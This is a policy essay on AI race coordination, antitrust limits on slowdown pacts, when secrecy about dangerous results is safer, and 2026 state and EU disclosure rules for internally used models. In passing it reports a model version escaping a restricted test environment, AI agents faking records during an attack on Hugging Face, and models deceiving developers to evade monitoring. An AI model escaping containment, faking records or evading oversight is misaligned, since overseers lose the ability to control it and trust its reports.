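Companies normally want their models to look good on the test, but a company approaching a binding limit would want its model to look worse, and could choose unusually difficult text to make that happen. To prevent this, an independent body would probably have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test on every company's newest model. That body would need access to some of the most valuable models in the world.

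### How other developers and critics responded

The disclosure won praise from people who often criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had, according to Mowshowitz. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. His point is a strong objection to setting a limit in advance, but it could also justify a stricter limit.

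The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* notes that neither the post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing to the proposal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief, who says that scores from different companies are not directly comparable. They may not have been responding to Pachocki.

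By 30 November, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, even if people could at first compare scores only between models from the same company. He wrote that Anthropic had said it preferred to measure capabilities directly but had not named a specific alternative.

The proposal also lacked much of what an agreement would need. Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Reuters, as cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, reported that he did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. In Askell and colleagues' terms, OpenAI made itself easier to trust but gave no one a way to detect cheating.

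### What companies said and what they changed

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on setting common safety standards and limiting "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also thought voluntary standards would work better if permanent outside evaluators could verify them. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day.

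Amodei's essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". An open letter can show competitors that they share a worry, and Askell and colleagues think such common knowledge can be critical for starting cooperation. But competitors can't tell from a letter whether the others have slowed down.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been in contact with Anthropic and Google for several weeks by mid-September, according to OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane. The companies did not publish what they had discussed.

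On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The same day, Amodei suggested a legal requirement to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports global rules and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman supports regulation. The article found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

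UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its security was not ready. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for part of the delay.

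These are real sacrifices, but the description of them is Anthropic's own, and a rival could not easily confirm that pretraining had stopped. The company may also have wanted better security for its own benefit, since it had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. OpenAI's main step was to publish its perplexity scores, which meant giving up some secrecy but did not require it to slow down. Its pauses in training earlier in 2026 followed accidents with its own agents. Each company acted alone, and no company is known to have slowed down in return for a rival doing the same.

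### What competition law allows

Even companies that trusted each other would have to worry about competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a deal between competitors to limit output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. It was written for companies that do research together, so it fits a joint safety laboratory much better than an agreement that each company will do less research.

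On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The consumers want an injunction and three times their losses.

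*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It treats Amodei's remark that companies would need a legal waiver as evidence that they knew they were coordinating. The case may fail, since several executives can support the same idea without having made an agreement. But the lawsuit gives companies a reason to say less in public about working together on safety, and outsiders would then know even less about what they had agreed.

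Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, and several antitrust experts agreed that existing law leaves room for such discussions. They cited an earlier statement by US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. Warnings like those the Frontier Model Forum passes on therefore probably carry little antitrust risk, but a joint limit on training carries much more.

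The requests grew broader than Amodei's wording suggested. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A month earlier, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to put an exemption into a defence bill.

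Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Lawmakers shared some of these doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, and Hanley and Rao called the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a safety slowdown needed special protection.

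The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would suit whichever company was ahead. But the law also discourages the promises most likely to make a slowdown last. A company can legally slow down on its own, but it alone loses ground if its rivals carry on. Telling a competitor "we will stop if you stop" protects it from being the only careful company, but a court might call that kind of offer a conspiracy. OpenAI's Charter could raise the same problem if the company agreed with a rival to stop competing.

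A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid this, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. By November Amodei had concluded that only a legal mandate could ensure everyone complied. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb its fixed costs more easily than small ones. Lawmakers could partly address that objection by applying the limits only to the largest training runs, which small companies can't afford.

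## When is secrecy the safer choice?

Secrecy is the safer choice when disclosing information would help attackers or careless developers more than it would help the people trying to stop them. This can be true of a method, a model's weights or an unfixed weakness in someone else's system, but is rarely true of a project's existence, purpose or safety record.

### The case for secrecy

A developer that doesn't know how dangerous a result is has a strong reason to wait, because it can still release the result later but can't undo publication. For example, once it posts a model's weights online, it can't recall the copies.

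Some results are much more useful for causing harm than for preventing it. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment in which they rewarded an AI drug-design program for toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new ones that it predicted would be even more toxic. The full list could have helped a poisoner more than a hospital, which could not have stocked an antidote to everything on it. The researchers published a warning but withheld the list.

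Research meant to make AI safer can also speed up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system by asking people which of its attempts they preferred. They saw it partly as safety research. Five years later the same technique helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. A safety group that found something similar today might reasonably fear that publishing it would leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

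Openness also makes a spy's work easier. Spies can read a published method without having to steal it, and code is harder to guard when 2,000 employees can copy it than when only 20 can. A careful developer might use the lead that secrecy protects to do more safety work, although hiding progress from rivals can also make a race more dangerous.

Keeping a result secret works only if everyone who has it stays quiet. If five laboratories independently discover the same dangerous method, and each decides on its own with a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A laboratory that wants to publish therefore has reason to ask first why others have not.

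### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publication can also help people build defences. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether it helps attackers or defenders more, including whether an adequate defence is possible and whether someone outside the scientific community would make the same discovery anyway.

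A simple calculation shows how these two factors combine. Let the harm be 100 if attackers know a method and nobody has prepared for it. Let *p* be the chance that attackers find the method on their own, and *f* the share of the harm that defenders can prevent once they know about it. Publishing leads to expected harm of 100(1 − *f*), because attackers and defenders both learn the method. The expected harm is 100*p* if the developer stays silent and 100*p*(1 − *f*) if it tells only the defenders. Publishing is therefore better than silence if *f* + *p* is greater than 1. The table uses invented values.

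| Discovery | *p* | *f* | Publish | Tell nobody | Tell only defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that defenders can easily fix | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Method that is hard to defend against | 0.3 | 0.2 | 80 | 30 | 24 |

Telling only the defenders gives the best result in both rows, but the discoverer must know who they are and trust them with the secret.

Shevlane and Dafoe show that AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours defence. They warn against assuming that the same is true of AI research. A software company can send one patch to millions of machines overnight, but no patch can stop people from believing a cloned voice on the telephone. Someone who finds a software flaw also usually knows which company to tell, whereas a method for writing more persuasive lies threatens everyone who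 reads, so there is no single company to tell.

Some AI weaknesses are much closer to software flaws, though. If a researcher finds a phrase that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, the developer can fix the problem, so it makes sense for the researcher to report it privately and then publish it.

### The physicists who tried to hide fission

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and so might a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, did not want German scientists to learn from colleagues abroad whether it did. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists not publish such results.

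In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn measured about two neutrons per split at Columbia University. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar work there, disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication. Joliot-Curie did not agree, and his team published its first finding in March and an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split in April. The Americans then published too. Within days of the April paper, German physicists had written to their government about the possible uses of uranium, and officials in Berlin met to discuss the subject before the end of the month.

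A second attempt to keep fission research secret did better. In 1940 American scientists set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication, and journals held back the sensitive ones. At Szilard's urging, Fermi also withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite could work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was less pure than he thought and concluded that it would not work. The German project then relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. This may be the best case of scientific secrecy slowing a dangerous project, but historians disagree about how much it mattered, because German officials also considered the cost of purer graphite.

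The sudden halt in publication hid the fission results, but it also revealed that somebody thought they were important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb.

### Two AI safety groups that chose secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". The institute would release results only if it specifically decided to, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety.

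Soares worried that the institute's new research might contain ideas that would speed up AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to share, and he wanted them to spend less time explaining their work to outsiders. He accepted that under the policy the institute would lose useful criticism, and that donors and recruits would find it harder to judge its work.

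In late 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. It later shifted its main effort to public communication and policy. The secrecy may have done some good if the work contained dangerous ideas, but outsiders can't tell. They also can't learn much from the failure, so another group might spend years on an approach MIRI already tried.

Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety, published its own secrecy policy in July 2022. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, had earlier helped found EleutherAI, a group that released large language models openly. Conjecture was mainly concerned about information that would bring AGI closer, which its staff might discover by accident while trying to make AI safer. The policy required staff to label every project as secret, private or public. They could discuss secret projects only with named people, private projects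 only with chosen groups, and public projects with anyone, using some discretion.

Keeping the list of people who know a secret short makes a leak less likely. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 60% with 10 people and only 8% with 50. But a short list also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake, which was Kokotajlo's objection to secret AGI.

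Conjecture later turned to selling AI products, and Leahy campaigned for governments to restrict advanced AI. When the company described its main research plan in 2023, it shared the goals but few technical details that outsiders could assess. Outsiders cannot tell how many harmful ideas its policy stopped from spreading, if any. Still, both organisations told the public that they existed, what they were trying to do and that they were keeping some results secret.

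### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced the same choice in April 2026 with a model that could do immediate harm. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to companies that make or protect widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. It wanted them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a model as good.

Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that nobody had known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company described a few flaws that developers had already fixed but withheld the details of the rest, because attackers could still exploit most of them.

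For some of the hidden flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its report, a short fingerprint computed from the document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the report, anyone can compute the report's hash and confirm that the company had written it by the time it published the original hash. Readers still had to take the company's word about how serious the hidden flaws were.

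The company was also fairly open about the model's faults. Its safety document described an earlier version that had broken out of a restricted test environment. Publishing this gave attackers little help and warned governments and other developers about the kind of behaviour to expect.

Critics objected that this arrangement left too much to one company. The Spectator Australia called it politically untenable for a private firm "to decide the fate of every entity in cyberspace". It also objected to the rumoured alternative, that the Trump administration would take control of Mythos. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may need protection as much as Apple does but is less likely to be invited.

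Restricted access also depends on good security. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that a leak involving Mythos in April showed Anthropic's practices were not good enough to guard dangerous capabilities. If criminals get hold of a restricted model, they have an advantage over every defender without access to it.

The head start lasts only until another developer releases something similar. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month and relied on safeguards such as monitoring users' requests and banning suspicious accounts. Transformer accepted that these might work but complained that every leading company was "grading its own homework". Even so, Anthropic's choice seems better than the obvious alternatives. Full release would have given attackers the model while thousands of flaws were still unfixed, and silence would have left most software companies with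 no reason to hurry to fix them.

### Hidden weaknesses in cryptography

In late November 2026, the Guardian reported that experts believed AI companies were holding back discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, passwords and messages. The experts thought the discoveries could disrupt the security of banks and governments within months, according to UNN's report on the story, *AI laboratories may be sitting on "bombshell" revelations capable of triggering chaos*. The best-known expert was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin.

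Aaronson's own posts were more careful, as Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) explains. On 24 November he mentioned rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a fast way to factor large numbers. Such a method would break RSA, a widely used encryption system that is secure only because factoring is so hard. He later added that this was only a rumour, and that what he considered nearly certain fell far short of fast factoring.

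The next day he wrote that he was virtually certain, from several reliable sources, that the companies had results that would break some current cryptography. He was much less confident about what the results were. On 27 November he said he had specific information that a theoretical advance was coming soon and would not put working systems in imminent danger, but he had none about the more alarming rumours.

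On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. They could judge this because Anthropic had published the work.

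The companies then confirmed part of Aaronson's main claim. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had told the American government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the results of 30 November and posed no immediate threat to the public.

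The companies did have unpublished cryptographic results, but no one has yet publicly confirmed a fast factoring method or demonstrated a practical attack on RSA. Outside cryptographers could check how serious the results of 30 November were, but they can't do the same for these weaknesses because the statement doesn't name the affected systems.

Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw would normally tell its maker privately and publish the details after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, works less well here because the weaknesses are in the mathematics. No single company can repair them, and everyone who uses the affected systems has to replace those systems. American federal agencies have until 2030 to finish, and Google is aiming for 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI hope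 to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. If they published their methods after 90 days, attackers could have them for years before most organisations had switched.

Saying nothing for years would also be dangerous. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has revealed that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that some data will be exposed if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. Here *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to switch to better encryption, and *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break the old kind. For example, if *x* is 5, *y* is 3 and *z* is 6, attackers will be able to read two years' worth of messages while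 they still matter. An early warning can shorten *y* without revealing how the attack works.

The government gave such a warning on 2 December, when the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the threat was, because the NSA called for immediate action on the same day that it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply and the shares of security companies soared. The government was also urging organisations to adopt new standards just after Anthropic had made the mathematics behind them look slightly weaker. That may still be good advice, but most organisations had to accept it on trust.

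Telling a government is also different from telling the people who can fix the problem. The NSA knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying before telling Microsoft. Hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a fix. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix. There is no evidence that the NSA is exploiting the new weaknesses, and this time it has urged people to switch. But banks and hospitals outside the United States also depend on this cryptography, and the joint statement mentions no other government.

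The companies are open about testing how well their models can break codes, but they keep the results secret. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A passage on Willison's blog (2026) had argued in July that there was no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since many new standards were still under consideration. A standard that survives such attacks deserves more trust, but only if people hear about successful attacks.

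### When the news itself is dangerous

In most of these cases, the people holding something back told the public roughly what it was. Someone who learns that a project exists and what it is for can ask to inspect it, prepare for what it might produce or object to it, but can't copy it from that alone. A developer can report that a model escaped from a test environment without explaining how it did so. If a safeguard is still in use and easy to defeat, the developer may need to fix it before reporting the weakness, which justifies a delay of weeks but doesn't justify hiding the safety record.

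The strongest case for secrecy is a discovery that people can repeat once they know it is possible. In April 2026 Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break a common kind of encryption with fewer resources. *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, by the blogger extrasmall0, explains that Google published only a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a method exists without revealing it. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson is not sure how much this precaution will help, since other groups might soon find the method now that they know it exists.

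Whether to announce such a discovery depends on how much the news would help rivals and how much faster it would make defenders act. The table gives a hypothetical example of a weakness that users can avoid only by replacing their encryption.

| What the discoverer does | Time until users have switched | Chance per year that a rival finds the method | Chance that a rival finds it before users have switched |
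|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 8 years | 5% | 34% |
| Issues a warning that helps rivals a little | 3 years | 10% | 27% |
| Issues a warning that helps rivals a lot | 3 years | 20% | 49% |

With these numbers, the warning is worthwhile if it raises a rival's yearly chance to less than about 13%. If users could do nothing to protect themselves, even a small hint to rivals would make silence safer.

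This argument can justify hiding a result but seldom a whole project. Columbia's physicists could let everyone know they were studying uranium while keeping their neutron counts secret. The Manhattan Project was an exception, because the scale of its spending on uranium would have revealed that the government thought a bomb would work. An AI project could be in the same position if it had a promising approach that nobody else took seriously, because its budget alone might alert rivals. Most frontier projects are not in this position, since their rivals already believe that very powerful AI is possible and are spending heavily to build it.

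Even in the exceptional case where secrecy is safer, developers need to hide their project only from those who might copy it. Someone with the authority to stop the project should still know about it. In the summer of 1939, after failing to keep the neutron results secret, Szilard helped write Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt. The warning informed an elected government, but it also helped start the American bomb project.

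## What must developers disclose now, and to whom?

No American or European law clearly requires a developer to tell the public about a model it uses only internally. As of early December 2026, California required the largest developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York and Illinois were weeks away from requiring the same. The European Union asks for much more detail, but mainly about models that companies put on the market.

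| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties above 10²⁵ calculations |
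| Trigger | Internal use, release or incident | As in California, plus developing a model in the state | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Reaching 10²⁵, release or incident |
| Do unreleased models count? | Yes, for risk summaries and incidents | Yes, for the same | Yes, for the same | Disputed |
| Who receives the information | Office of Emergency Services; the public at release | Department of Financial Services; the public at release | Emergency agency and attorney general; the public at release | European Commission |
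| Deadline | Summaries every 3 months; incidents within 15 days | Summaries every 3 months; incidents within 72 hours | Summaries every 3 months; incidents within 72 hours | Notification within 2 weeks; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

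### Three state laws

The state laws share most of their wording. California's, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those for later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

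A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's monitoring.

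The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's Office of Emergency Services may show these summaries only to staff who need them, and the public has no right to see them. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the company choose the other schedule as long as it informs the office, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree. None of the three laws requires a summary to name each model or include the underlying test results.

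The public learns about a particular model only when the developer releases it. The developer must then publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so Anthropic could let METR study its three unreleased models without having to publish anything about them.

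Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

All three laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, but they define these narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only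 if the agents' faked records met the criteria for deception, which is open to argument. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Only large developers face fines for breaking these rules. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A company might risk a fine that size to protect a valuable secret, though it would also risk the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the state.

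New York adds a form of registration. The law's final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is private, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The state will publish a list of the companies that file, but the law doesn't require them to list their models. Illinois has a similar rule. Registration would reveal more secret projects if it applied to small companies, because a company with half a billion dollars in revenue is seldom hidden.

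Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring a yearly independent audit, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says is a first for an American state. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor read unredacted documents, although the company may forbid copying or note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law's disclosure rules, but doesn't have to test any models. An auditor could still notice that a model was missing from the company's risk assessments, which a state official reading only the summaries could not.

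### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends.

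The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign it promise to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code's safety chapter, the report should describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A company that sells a coding model and also uses it to write its successor's training code should therefore report both uses.

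The Model Report is due when the company puts a model on the market. For a model that stays in house, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that the regulator mainly receives the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The regulator should also receive reports of serious incidents, because the Code's rules on incident reporting cover a model's whole life.

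Whether the Act applies to internal models is disputed. Kwon and Casper think it usually does, because its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's use of its own system. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at its start), a model counts as being on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most useful internal models would meet this description, since the company has to connect them to its code and tools. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models should not qualify.

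The same recital also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This favours Kwon and Casper's reading, although recitals only help courts interpret a law and can't create duties. A company has a simpler argument if only its staff in California use the model. The Act refers to own use *in the Union*, so the company could argue that it owes the Commission nothing.

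Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, far more than any American state can impose. But the Commission can use these powers only if it knows the model exists.

### Federal law and the White House Accord

The US federal government briefly required companies to report on some AI models even if they had no plans to release them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report on their training, security and safety tests, and on who held the model's weights. Because the duty began when a company intended to build such a model, the company could not avoid it by keeping the model in house. In September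 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order puts financial pressure on states but can't repeal their laws. In March the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it found too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

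In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have faced an audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

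By early December, Congress had passed no law overriding the state rules. In July, Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to California's or New York's law but thought Illinois's might be more open to challenge because of its audits. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it was still unclear what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A later federal law could make much of the table out of date.

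On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A signatory that hid a model from its auditor would break its promise, but not necessarily any law. Other companies, including Safe Superintelligence, did not sign.

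### Projects that escape the rules

A small company can build a powerful model without having to report much. Safe Superintelligence has said it will sell nothing before superintelligence, so its revenue is presumably far below $500 million. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, it would have to report a critical safety incident to California, but not publish a framework or summarise the risks of internal use. It could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to report the incident, because the fines apply only to large developers. A developer that stayed below 10²⁶ would have no duties under the law. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

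Large companies can avoid the more detailed reports by not releasing a model. In all three states, a framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that no one has defined *extensively* in the California and New York laws. It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the time they spend on it, or how much the company depends on the model's work. A developer could therefore say it was still testing a model that already wrote much of its code.

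Other changes can happen between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company decides whether any single change was large enough to disclose. The Code of Practice requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has more tools, but the company also decides whether a change is material.

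Even when a report arrives on time, officials in California and New York have no independent way to check it. Kwon and Casper also criticise California for having no register of the developers its law covers. The lack of a register is probably a minor problem, since few companies have both a frontier model and $500 million in revenue, and officials could easily list them. Officials would find it much harder to learn which models those companies have.

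Government projects are largely exempt. The state laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois define a developer as a *nongovernmental* person or organisation. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. These laws would therefore reveal almost nothing about a national project that could most easily hide its best system.

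Kwon and Casper accept that it is hard to regulate internal use without burdening ordinary research. Engineers who use a model to write code for the next one are doing research and relying on a working product at the same time. A company would have to file many reports if each experiment counted as a new deployment.

### A model that nobody can buy

Suppose a company in San Francisco sells a chatbot and earned $2 billion in 2026. On 5 April 2027, it finishes training a much stronger model, using 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. The company never gives customers access to this model but uses it to work on the code for its successor.

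California is the only state clearly entitled to information about the model. If the company sent its last summary on 31 March, the next is due at the end of June, 86 days after the model started work. By then the company may have retrained the model several times. The summary has to cover any assessment the company has made of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the company might write only that it considers them low. The company has not released the model, so it does not have to publish anything specifically about it.

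If the company opens a New York office where engineers use the model, it must file a disclosure statement and send New York summaries too. The statement would name the company but not the model. If staff in Dublin also use the model, the Commission would have a good argument that the company must notify it, though the company could dispute this.

If the company had earned only $100 million, it would not have to send California or New York any summaries. If it had trained the model with 8 × 10²⁵ calculations, it would not have to report incidents to them either, although the model would still be above the European threshold.

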